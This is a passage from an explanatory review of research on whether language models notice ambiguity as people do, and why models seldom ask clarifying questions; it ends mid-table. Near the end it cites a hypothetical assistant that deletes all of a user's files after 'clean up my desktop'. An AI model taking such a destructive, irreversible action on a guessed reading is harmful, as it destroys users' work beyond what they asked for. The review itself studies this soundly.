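Suppose a person and a model each miss the ambiguity in 40 of 100 ambiguous sentences. Their miss rates are equal, but the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 40 sentences. A person checking the model's work would catch all of its misses if there were no overlap and none if the overlap were complete. If their misses were unrelated, they would miss about 16 of the same sentences, because 40% of 40% is 16%.

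The phi coefficient measures this overlap. If the person misses a share *p* of the sentences, the model misses a share *m*, and both miss a share *b*, then

φ = (*b* − *pm*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)*m*(1 − *m*))

In the example, φ is 1 if the two miss the same sentences, 0 if they share 16 misses, and about −0.67 if they share none.

A difference in rates doesn't show that a model has blind spots of its own. If a person misses 40 sentences and a model misses only 20 of those same 40, the model does better, but the person still can't catch any of its misses. Averages for whole types of sentence can also mislead, because a person and a model may both find ambiguous structures harder than ambiguous words but miss different sentences within each type.

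### Who bored Brian?

The most direct comparison uses pronouns. Yuan, Malaviya and Yatskar (2023), in *AmbiCoref*, built pairs of sentences that differ only in a verb or phrase:

- "Emily told Jessica that she saw Brian." Most readers take "she" to be Emily.
- "Emily told Jessica that she bored Brian." Either woman may have bored him.

The verb presumably matters because Jessica would already know whom she had seen, but might need Emily to tell her that she had been boring. The sentences in other pairs differ in the reason given for an action or in the timing of a gift. In "Abby called Jane because she wanted to apologize", "she" is Abby, but in "Abby called Jane because she is leaving soon", "she" could be either woman.

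Three crowdworkers per sentence judged 625 of these sentences. They chose among five answers: definitely the first person, probably the first person, mostly ambiguous, probably the second person, and definitely the second person. They usually chose the intended person when the sentence was clear, but their answers moved towards the middle of the scale when it was ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues also tested five older programs that link pronouns to names, and four of them hardly changed their answers.

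*Correct-Detect* gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B the same instructions as the crowdworkers and 1,930 of the sentences, three times each. GPT-4o named the intended person, as "definitely" or "probably", in 79.5% of its answers to clear sentences, compared with 76.8% for people. Llama did so in 43.1%, largely because it called so many clear sentences ambiguous. GPT-4o chose "mostly ambiguous" slightly more often for the ambiguous sentences than for the clear ones, while Llama's answers barely changed. People adjusted their answers more than GPT-4o did when a pronoun was unclear.

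### Three people, or one model three times

The researchers also counted how often all three answers to a sentence were identical.

| | Clear sentences | Ambiguous sentences | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21.6% | 9.4% | 12.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 40.4% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 23.6% | 2.1 points |

*Correct-Detect* compares answers from three different people with answers from one model asked three times. These figures therefore don't support its conclusion that people respond to ambiguity about four times as strongly as models.

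Suppose half of all readers are certain that "she" is Emily and the other half are certain that she is Jessica. Three readers picked at random would all agree only 25% of the time, but one reader asked three times would give the same answer each time. A model that behaved exactly like one of these readers would score 100% agreement and look insensitive to ambiguity.

More generally, if a share *q*ᵢ of readers choose answer *i*, three readers all agree with probability

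Σ *q*ᵢ³

With five equally popular answers, this figure would be 4%, so the crowdworkers' 9.4% means they disagreed a great deal. For a model, the shares come from its own repeated answers, which also depend on how much randomness its settings allow.

The human figure mostly measures disagreement between readers, while the model figure measures how much a single model's answers vary. Two models can disagree even if each answers consistently, as the tuned Qwen models did when each settled on a different translation of the phrase about the cat. A fairer test would ask the same people several times, or compare three people with three different models. The count also treats "definitely Emily" and "probably Emily" as different answers, so some of the human disagreement may come from differences in how people use the word "probably".

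### Flagging unclear pronouns and resolving clear ones

*Correct-Detect* then dropped the five-point scale. In the simplest version, the models received only a sentence and a question such as "Who bored Brian?" Other versions mentioned ambiguity or doubt. The table shows the human results on the original scale and some of the model results.

| Reader and instructions | Ambiguous sentences flagged | Clear sentences answered correctly |
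|---|---|---|
| People, five-point scale | 78.5% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o, question only | 22.9% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o, told to answer "Ambiguous" if the question is | 83.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o, asked whether "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 99.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, question only | 3.7% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to answer "Ambiguous" if the question is | 5.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to think step by step | 75.2% | 42.9% |
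| o3, told to answer "Ambiguous" if the question is | 73.2% | 41.6% |

No instructions made a model good at both flagging ambiguous sentences and getting clear ones right. The more ambiguous sentences a model flagged, the fewer clear ones it usually got right. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, showed the same pattern. The researchers call this the Correct-Detect trade-off and suspect it arises because training rewards confident guesses more than admitting doubt.

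People seem to avoid the trade-off partly because the scoring helped them. "Probably Emily" counted as flagging the ambiguity if the sentence was ambiguous, and as a correct answer if "she" was clearly Emily. Someone who always said "probably", and named the intended person whenever there was one, would have scored 100% on both tasks. The instructions asked the models to name a person or say "ambiguous", so they didn't have this option.

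We can make the comparison fairer by counting "probably" as flagging ambiguity in both the ambiguous and the clear sentences. For the clear sentences, people named the intended person with "definitely" 50.9% of the time and with "probably" 26% of the time, so their false alarm rate was at least 26% and at most 49%. With a hit rate of 78.5%, their d′ was between about 0.8 and 1.4.

With instructions to answer "Ambiguous" if the question was ambiguous, GPT-4o had a false alarm rate of at most 58%, which gives a d′ of at least 0.8. When asked about "the ambiguity here", it had a d′ of at least 1.0. These ranges overlap with the human range, so GPT-4o may have been as good as people at telling unclear pronouns from clear ones.

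People would face this trade-off too, as any imperfect detector does. The wording of the request had a strikingly large effect on GPT-4o's threshold. The crowdworkers never saw the alternative wordings, so we don't know how much their threshold would have moved. One instruction led GPT-4o to flag 83% of the ambiguous sentences but led Llama to flag only 6%.

The question-only results come closest to showing whether models notice ambiguity unprompted. GPT-4o mentioned the ambiguity in about a quarter of its answers to ambiguous sentences, and Llama almost never did. There is no comparable human figure because the crowdworkers were always shown "mostly ambiguous" as an option.

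### When GPT-5 asked for context

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a newer model. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant several people, one specific person, or anyone who fitted a description. The study compared 73 people with more than 40 combinations of models and prompts on 174 comments. Kimi K3, an open model, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 of the people, who were local students or said they had expertise in English, was right 86.2% of the time, and the best individual scored 95.7%.

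These scores measure how well readers resolve a pronoun, not whether they notice that it can't be resolved, because Hartmann left out comments that were still ambiguous in context. But some comments made sense only with the rest of the discussion, which GPT-5 could open through a link. It opened the link for 28 of the 34 comments that needed it and for 78 others, around half of the rest. When the prompt told it to be cautious about opening links, it did so for 14 of the 34 and only 11 others. By a rough calculation, its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.9 without the warning and 1.2 with it, so the warning mainly raised GPT-5's threshold for opening links.

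GPT-5 was right about 94% of the comments it judged without opening the discussion and 84% of those it judged after opening it. Hartmann suggests that the extra text made it less accurate, but it may have opened the discussion for the comments that were harder to judge.

People and models also had trouble with different comments. Kimi K3 had the most difficulty when "they" meant one specific person, while people had the most difficulty when it meant anyone who fitted a description. Part of the difference came from the instructions, which told readers to treat "everyone" and "no one" as plural but defined the categories in a way that suggested otherwise. The models tended to follow the explicit rule, while many people seem to have followed the definition. This explains only a little of the gap, because accepting the other answer for the three affected comments raised the average of a selected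 group of the better human annotators only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

### The son of the man who had a beard

The experiment on the maid and the princess found that readers slightly favoured the princess, the nearer of the two nouns. Lee, Scheinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who Relies More on World Knowledge and Bias for Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution*, tested whether models have the same preference. They wrote 96 sets of sentences like these:

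- "The doctor met the son of the man who had a beard." Either may have the beard.
- "The doctor met the son of the woman who had a beard." The son is the more likely one.
- "The doctor met the daughter of the man who had a beard." The man is the more likely one.

Sixty-five native English speakers and three models chose between the two nouns.

| Choice | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
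|---|---|---|---|---|
| The farther noun ("the son") when either was plausible | 27% | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| The farther noun when it was more plausible | 64% | 73% | 74% | 58% |
| The nearer noun when it was more plausible | 89% | 100% | 98% | 95% |

People and models both favoured the nearer noun, and the models did so somewhat more strongly. The test shows which reading they preferred, but not whether they noticed the ambiguity, because they could not answer that both readings were possible.

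Lee and colleagues also gave the models versions of the sentences in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. Earlier studies had found that Chinese speakers favour the nearer noun, as English speakers do, while speakers of the other four languages favour the farther one. The models mostly favoured the nearer noun in every language. If this is right, a Spanish speaker and a model could, without hesitation, read the same instruction differently.

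But the researchers tested people only in English, so the human preferences in the other languages come from other experiments that used different sentences. Llama also chose the farther noun slightly more than half the time in Russian and Spanish. The order of the answers sometimes mattered more than the language. In Korean, Llama chose the farther noun 23% of the time with one order and 55% with the other.

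The English results include a small comparison of 18 sentences in which all three models chose the less plausible of two nouns. For 11 of these sentences, at least ten people made the same choice, roughly half of those who saw each sentence. At least one person made it for all but one of the 18. This suggests that some of the same sentences misled both the models and people. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how many of the other sentences also misled ten or more people.

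### Recovering from a wrong turn

A garden-path sentence, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", leads readers towards one interpretation and then forces them to abandon it. In "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly", the boy was washing himself, but most readers first think he was washing the dog.

These sentences test whether a reader recovers from a misreading, not whether the reader is aware of two meanings, because only one meaning is left by the end. Someone who says the boy washed the dog has kept part of the abandoned reading, as many of Christianson and colleagues' readers did with Anna and the baby. A reader who answers correctly may have recovered without noticing anything, or may never have been misled.

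Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models questions such as "Did the boy wash the dog?" and counted "no" as correct. Each person saw only one sentence, so nobody could get used to the garden path, and the sentence appeared one word at a time. Ten people answered each question. The researchers varied how plausible the misreading was, and reordered the sentences to remove the garden path ("The dog barked loudly while the boy washed"). The table shows the results for people and for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

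| Sentence | People, garden path | People, reordered | Gemma 2 9B, garden path | Gemma 2 9B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" | 13% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods" | 48% | 56% | 36% | 55% |
| "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" | 30% | 64% | 20% | 46% |

Gemma's results rose and fell much as people's did. But many of the wrong answers are probably reasonable guesses rather than misreadings. A man who is hunting while a deer runs into the woods may well be hunting the deer, and 80% of people thought he was even when the sentence had no garden path. The sentences about washing are better evidence of misreading, because a boy who "washed", with no object given, was washing himself. Removing the garden path from those sentences doubled people's accuracy.

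The strongest model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% across all conditions, compared with 37% for people. But the people had a harder task, because each word disappeared after less than half a second, while the models had the whole sentence available.

This study also shows why researchers should compare individual items. The averages for the six conditions fell in much the same order for models of every size as they did for people. Larger models matched people better than smaller ones did, but this difference appeared only when Amouyal and colleagues ranked every item by difficulty.

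The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes an eye-tracking study of similar sentences, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion". Researchers used the probabilities that language models assign to words to predict how people would read. The predictions worked well for how long people paused at an unexpected word before reading on, but badly for how often they looked back. At the word that exposed the misreading, people were about 92% more likely than otherwise to look back, while the largest increase predicted was 8%. They spent an extra 584 milliseconds rereading, while the largest prediction was 29 milliseconds.

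A model that doesn't get confused where people do may mislead developers who use it to predict how people will respond to another model's instructions. The National Science Foundation gives the example of instructions for putting up a shelf that leave unclear whether to drill before or after finding the wall stud. The model might judge these instructions clear. The eye-tracking results support this worry only indirectly, because they test predictions calculated from word probabilities, and the models weren't asked which sentences would confuse people.

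### Which sense of the word?

Ambiguous words have produced the best item-by-item comparison. In *AmbiStory* (Gehring and Roth, 2025), people rated how plausible one sense of a word was in a short story, from 1 to 5. In one story, a performer waits in front of a large audience for "his cue", and the last sentence says that he was ready to play snooker. People rated how plausible it was that the cue was a stick. The dataset has 1,899 stories and 19,049 ratings, and at least five people rated each sense in each story.

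Seven models rated the same senses. Gehring and Roth used Spearman's correlation to compare each model's ratings with people's average ratings. It measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the items, and is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. DeepSeek-V3 did best, at 0.77. GPT-4o and o3 reached about 0.75, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored below 0.5.

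The researchers give 0.83 as the best score people can achieve. They calculated it by comparing each person's ratings with those of the others who rated the same items, then averaging the best person's score from each group. A typical person would score lower, so the leading models may have predicted the average reader's judgement as well as an ordinary reader could.

They still had room for improvement. Averages of five people's ratings are noisy, and we can estimate by how much. If single raters agree at level *a*, the average of *n* ratings has a reliability of roughly

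*na* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*a*)

Here *a* was 0.51, so the averages had a reliability of about 0.84. Even perfect predictions of what people in general think would correlate with these averages at only about 0.91 (the square root of 0.84). DeepSeek-V3's correlation was 0.77, well below that, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain all of the difference.

In the snooker story, people gave the stick an average rating of 2.8, but DeepSeek-V3 gave it 5 and GPT-4o gave it 4, apparently because "snooker" is closely associated with that kind of cue. Most models, though not o3, did worse when the story had no final sentence to suggest a meaning, while people agreed with each other about equally well with or without one.

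People also overlooked some meanings. In a story about a hotel with "pretty lousy" blankets, all the annotators gave the sense "very bad" a 5, but they gave "infested with lice" only 2s and 3s. Their comments suggested that they often didn't consider rarer senses unless something in the story supported them. The annotators saw a definition of the sense they were rating, so the ratings don't show who would have thought of lice unprompted.

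A 2026 competition reused the dataset and asked competitors to predict people's average ratings (*SwanNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 5*, 2026). One entry, *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2026 Task 5* (2026), reports a correlation of 0.73 for GPT-4o with a more structured prompt, close to the original result. Both results come from GPT-4o, so we can't tell from them whether newer models do better.

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Context and POS in Action*, found a much larger gap between people and models in Chinese. They used 64 words with two meanings, such as *fěnsī*, which can mean vermicelli or fans. Readers saw two sentences containing the same word and rated how similar its meanings were. In one pair, artists complain about unpalatable *fěnsī* in the first sentence and out-of-control *fěnsī* in the second. People were right 86.9% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3 8B, 68.9%.

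The human figure excludes participants who scored below 70%, and the same rule would have excluded every model. All the models were small, so the gap is weak evidence about leading models. The sentences usually made the intended meaning clear, so the test measured how well people and models chose the right meaning in context.

Xie and colleagues also report that only people used parts of speech. When two nearly identical sentences used a word in different senses, people responded more slowly if one sense was a noun and the other a verb. Qwen3 8B showed no such effect. The researchers suggest that using parts of speech may explain why people were more accurate, but slower responses are weak evidence that it helped them. There was also some overlap in which pairs were hard for people and models. People took longer on pairs for which the smaller Qwen3 4B assigned the answer a lower probability.

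### Results by type of ambiguity

None of these experiments tested scope ambiguity. The table summarises the other types.

| Type | What people do | What models do | Do they agree? | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear pronoun | Move from "definitely" towards "probably" and "ambiguous" | GPT-4o's answers move slightly, Llama 3.1's hardly at all | Partly. GPT-4o may detect unclear pronouns as well as people do, but its threshold depends heavily on the prompt | *Correct-Detect*: fairly direct for prompted recognition, since people and models used the same scale |
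| Meaning of "they" | Have most trouble when it means anyone who fits a description | The best model has most trouble when it means one specific person | Not on what is hardest | Hartmann: indirect, since the study left out comments that stayed ambiguous |
| Relative clause | Favour the nearer noun in English | Favour it more strongly, in most languages tested | Yes in English, perhaps not in Spanish, Russian, Japanese or Korean | Lee and colleagues: indirect, since readers had to choose one noun |
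| Garden path | Often keep part of the abandoned reading | Do the same, but the strongest models do it less | Largely, on which types are hard | Amouyal and colleagues: indirect, since only one meaning remains |
| Word sense in a story | Usually prefer one sense and overlook rare ones | The best models rank the senses in a similar order | Largely, except where a keyword misleads the models | Gehring and Roth: direct for plausibility of individual items, indirect for noticing |
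| Chinese homonym | Usually recognise whether the meaning is the same | Small models do much worse | Less accurate, but with some overlap in difficulty | Xie and colleagues: indirect, since the context usually settled the meaning |

### Evidence for separate blind spots

None of these studies reports φ or a similar measure of association between the ambiguities that people miss and those that models miss. The clearest sign of a weakness in models that people mostly don't share comes from the sentences with unambiguous pronouns in *Correct-Detect*. GPT-4o answered "definitely", with the right person, for 52% of the sentences about men but only 35% of those about women. The figures were 48% and 29% for Llama, and 53% and 49% for people, so the sentences about women were hardly more difficult for human readers. A person checking the models' answers would have a good chance of catching these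 errors.

Another difference between GPT-4o and people was mostly an effect of the instructions. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o resolved 91% of clear pronouns when the pronoun was the subject of its clause, as in "she saw Brian", but only 65% when it was the object. People resolved 80% of subject pronouns and 83% of object pronouns. With only the sentence and the question in the prompt, GPT-4o's score for object pronouns rose to 89%.

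Research on longer texts suggests that people and models have difficulty with the same passages. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated 14 text-classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a passage contains moral rhetoric. The three researchers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, applied the same written rules to 100 texts per task. The models agreed with a given researcher less often on texts on which the other two disagreed. This is partly inevitable, because nobody can reliably match an answer that varies from person to person.

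The disagreement among the models themselves is better evidence. If a share *p* of the models answer "yes" to a text, Nakamura and colleagues measure their disagreement as

2*p*(1 − *p*)

Disagreement among the models is 0 when they all agree and 0.5 when they are evenly split. In the seven tasks on which the researchers agreed with each other best, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 for texts on which the researchers were unanimous and 0.250 for those on which they disagreed. The other seven tasks gave almost the same result. The rules caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among them rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance, and most of the recent models also agreed with them more.

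Many of these disputes are probably about vagueness. Two people can understand a passage the same way and still disagree about whether it is moral enough to count as moral rhetoric. The study also doesn't show that any model detected that a text was open to dispute.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared people and models on 20 university free-speech policies. When models' interpretations of a policy differed more as they applied it, people's interpretations tended to differ more too. When a model rated how ambiguous each policy was, its ratings were only weakly related to how much people disagreed. With 20 policies, the exact strength of either relationship is uncertain, but comparing several applications of a rule seems more informative than asking a model whether the rule is clear.

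Several models may still agree on a text that people read differently. In the political science tasks, the models' average disagreement was 0.250, slightly lower than if 13 models had split 11 to 2. So most of the models usually gave the same answer on the texts that divided people.

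## Why models answer when they could ask

Recognising an ambiguity helps a user only if the model acts on it. Models usually answer an ambiguous question as if it had one meaning, even when they would call it ambiguous if asked.

### A thousand search questions

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie used the same questions to test whether models recognise ambiguity and how they respond to it. They randomly sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from real Google searches. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous and 425 as clear, and had rewritten each ambiguous question as several specific ones. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Many of the questions marked ambiguous are underspecified rather than strictly ambiguous.

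Ten models first answered the questions, then judged whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, recorded which answers contained a clarifying question. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | d′ | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
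| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When given the questions to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous ones, and seven did so on less than 1%. GPT-4.1 recognised about 434 of the 575 ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only about two.

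The true asking rates may be somewhat higher, because GPT-5 nano's labels are inconsistent. It labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer and almost none as containing a refusal or clarifying question, yet it labeled only 91.7% as answers alone. Even if all the other replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one only 8.3% of the time. The instructions may also have discouraged questions, since Su and Cardie say the models were told to answer directly.

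The paper came out in May 2026 but tested older models. One of its appendix tables lists Claude 4.5 models where the rest of the paper lists Claude 3.5. Newer models seem to have the same habit, though. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* found it in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

### How much did the models know?

The title overstates how well the models could recognise ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also called about half of the clear questions ambiguous. If it had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 654 of the 1,000 questions, 220 of which were clear. Qwen2.5 14B could hardly tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had almost the same d′, which means they separated clear from ambiguous questions about equally well. GPT-4 recognised far fewer of the ambiguous questions, only 15%, because it needed much stronger evidence before calling a question ambiguous.

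Su and Cardie repeated the tasks with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, and made most models less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and dropped further on clear ones, from 5.4% to 0.5%. Haiku probably made some of its earlier requests because it lacked the information to answer, rather than because it was unsure what the user meant.

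Su and Cardie argue that the models treated the passages as a sign that a question was answerable, and did not use them to look for other readings. The judgements partly support this, because most models were less likely to call a question ambiguous when given passages, whether it was or not. But the passages also seem to have helped the models tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, since d′ rose in nine of the ten models, from about 0.6 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

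### Shared names and unclear scope

When a model correctly called a question ambiguous, it also had to explain why. GPT-5 sorted these explanations into types, and Su and Cardie compared the results with the reasons people gave. Almost every model cited names shared by several people or things, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", more often than people did, and works with several versions somewhat more often. They cited scope, or how broad an answer the user wants, less often than people did. For example, the answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

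This suggests that people and models more easily notice different kinds of ambiguity. A model trained on text about several Ben Stones can link the name to more than one person, but "Europe" is a correct answer to the question about the war, so nothing signals to the model that it may be too broad. The evidence is limited because a model sorted the questions by type, and the line between types is often unclear. For example, a question about a sports franchise might be ambiguous because of a shared name, a version or a scope.

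### Does training discourage questions?

Su and Cardie suggest that models do not mention the ambiguity they detect because training rewards direct answers. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare possible replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) offer a more specific explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. The people comparing replies usually see only the model's next turn, so a clarifying question looks incomplete to them. Its benefit comes only after the user has replied and the model has answered.

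According to *STaR-GATE* (2024), Shaikh and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences asked fewer follow-up questions. People seem to like clarifying questions when they consider the whole exchange. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators considered each of 100 ambiguous questions. For 59 questions, most annotators preferred to answer a clarifying question and then get the answer they wanted, while for 33, most preferred a list of answers to every reading. But they did not compare the clarifying question with a single confident answer, which is what models usually give.

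Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They used questions with several accepted answers, including ones from AmbigQA, and treated each answer as the one a particular user wanted. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model wrote several clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A second model played each user and replied to each clarifying question.
3. A third model used the reply to give that user a final answer.
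4. The researchers scored each clarifying question or direct answer by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

If *k* users have the same question and *c*ᵢ is 1 when user *i* gets the right answer and 0 otherwise, the score is

(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ) / *k*

Suppose three people ask who played Annie, each with a different version in mind. A direct answer satisfies one of them and scores 1/3. Asking "Which version do you mean?" scores 1 if the model then answers all three correctly. If the scores tie, the direct answer is preferred, so the scoring doesn't favor asking when a question is clear. Training then makes the preferred reply more likely and the other less likely.

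The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model. F1 measures how well the final answers matched the ones the users wanted.

| Training | How often it asked | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Never | 24.8 |
| Always ask, learning from examples | Always | 31.5 |
| The same, then an ordinary reward model that scores single replies | Always | 30.9 |
| The same, but with scores from later turns | Always | 36.5 |
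| Choose whether to ask, learning from examples | 40% | 28.2 |
| The same, then scores from later turns | 57% | 29.1 |

Scores from later turns clearly produced better questions than the ordinary reward model did. However, that comparison involved only clarifying questions, so it doesn't show that ordinary scores favour answers over questions. The later-turn scores also had the advantage of using the dataset's correct answers.

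When models could choose between answering and asking, training them with rewards based on later turns of the conversation made them ask more often. Llama 2 7B's rate of asking rose from 12% to 56%, so changing the reward can change how often a model asks. But no comparable model was trained to make this choice using ordinary scores for single replies, so we can't tell whether those scores caused the original reluctance to ask.

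Llama 2 did not become much better at recognising ambiguity. Its decisions about whether to ask matched the human labels 53.7% of the time, while asking at random at the same rate would have matched 52.1%. It did better at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer would be right. It seems to have learned when asking would improve its answer, which is useful but different from noticing that the user's words have two meanings.

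The simulated users probably made asking look too helpful. Asking raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but the simulated users knew the answer and may still have given hints, which real users couldn't do if they didn't know the answer.

In *It Depends* (2025), preference training on unclear references made clarifying questions the most common type of reply in one setting, at 60%. Preference training can therefore encourage questions or suppress them, depending on which replies it rewards.

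Models may also have learned the habit from people. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person told another what to build. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording. One was told to do "the same thing", went ahead, and then had to mirror a lot of work. Models shown the same conversations sometimes did ask, and in one case offered the two possible meanings of "the previous one". If people rarely ask such questions, a model trained on their conversations has few examples to learn from, whatever its later training rewards.

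### Using a model's own uncertainty

Other methods use a model's uncertainty to decide when it should ask. The simplest is to have the model answer the same question several times and ask for clarification if the answers differ. *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026) describes a related method, IntentSim, which simulates what different users might have meant and calculates the entropy of those intentions. The higher the entropy, the more a clarifying question is likely to help.

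Repeated answers can mislead in two ways. They may vary because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, even if the question is clear. And a model that always chooses the same reading will appear certain, as the tuned Qwen models did when each gave its own translation of the phrase about the cat. Simulating users avoids the second problem only if the simulated users include some with the other reading.

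Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, tested repeated answers against a training method of their own, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity. They start with AmbigQA questions that a model handles wrongly and have the model rewrite each one with more detail. For example, "How many pages in a brave new world?" becomes a question about the 1932 edition of Aldous Huxley's book. They then calculate

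information gain = *H*(original question) − *H*(rewritten question)

where *H* is the model's average uncertainty about each next word of the question. If the gain exceeds a threshold, they treat the original as ambiguous for that model, whatever the annotators said. They pair it with a request for clarification ("Which edition of the book are you interested in?") and train the model on these pairs, mixed with an equal number of questions it already answered correctly.

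The results below are for Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions it was not trained on, one of trivia and one with answers that depend on location. The score for ambiguous questions rewards asking for clarification on them and penalises asking for it on clear ones. The score for clear questions rewards correct answers and penalises answering ambiguous questions.

| Method | Trivia, ambiguous | Trivia, clear | Places, ambiguous | Places, clear |
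|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | 0.0 | 47.7 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Instructions about ambiguity | 68.1 | 27.2 | 32.4 | 7.3 |
| Compare repeated answers | 72.6 | 53.1 | 34.4 | 6.8 |
| Train on all the annotators' labels | 71.3 | 58.1 | 41.5 | 37.7 |
| Train on perceived ambiguity | 75.7 | 59.3 | 43.1 | 41.0 |

Without help, the model never asked for clarification. Instructions about ambiguity got it to ask, but also made it much worse at answering clear questions. Comparing repeated answers detected ambiguity fairly well in trivia questions but poorly in questions about places. The results of this method also varied by model, and Mistral 7B scored only 17.0 on ambiguous trivia questions.

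Training on perceived ambiguity did best in these tests, with fewer than a third as many examples as training on all the labels. It is less clear why, because adding detail to a question can make its words more predictable even if its meaning was already clear. Choosing examples by perceived ambiguity still helped. On ambiguous trivia questions, Kim and colleagues' model scored 75.7 with examples chosen this way and 72.1 with randomly chosen ambiguous examples.

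An important limitation of the method is that it trains a model to act on the ambiguity it detects but doesn't supply readings the model lacks. Kim and colleagues give the example of a question about a "national championship". A model that has information about championships in both tennis and golf may detect the ambiguity, but it probably won't if it has information about only one.

### When a question is worth asking

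A model that asked about every possible second reading would be exhausting to use. A model can instead use the writer's rule for rewording an instruction, with *c* now as the cost of asking. If *p* is the chance of a wrong reading and *L* is its cost, the model should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

Suppose someone asks who played Annie without saying which of three versions they mean. Suppose also that reading and answering a clarifying question takes 10 seconds, and correcting a wrong guess takes 12. The model should ask only if its guess has more than an 83% chance of being wrong. Even if the three versions are equally likely, that chance is 67%, so the model should guess. It should also say which version it means, because a user who gets only a name may not notice a mistake, and the mistake could then waste much more than 12 seconds.

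A model that misreads an instruction to delete something can do far more harm. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. Suppose the files took 20 hours (1,200 minutes) to create and have no backup, and confirming the deletion takes one minute. If there is more than a 1 in 1,200 chance that the user wanted to keep the files, the model should ask.

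Models' guesses are often right, which is a good reason to guess without asking when users can easily see and correct a mistake, but not when a mistake does serious damage. Suppose a model guesses correctly 95% of the time, both on questions about films and on requests to clean up a desktop. Over 1,000 film questions, users would spend 10 minutes correcting wrong guesses, but nearly three hours answering the model's questions if it asked every time. Over 1,000 desktop requests, wrong guesses would destroy 1,000 hours of work, while asking every time would take about 17 hours.

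The rule also assumes that asking leads to the right result. GPT-4.1 answered only 55% of Su and Cardie's rewritten questions correctly, so it would often have failed even after learning what the user meant. If *r* is the chance that asking prevents the loss, the model should ask only when *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *c*.

A more serious problem is that a model that detects only one reading will, like the writer, set *p* to zero. Requiring confirmation before every irreversible action is safer than relying on the model to detect ambiguity.

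### What a question does to the user

Asking may also have a drawback that users don't notice. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Everyone got one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each violated one requirement. For instance, a response might respect the user's preference to install the lock themselves but specify two-week delivery when they needed the lock in place within a week.

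| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
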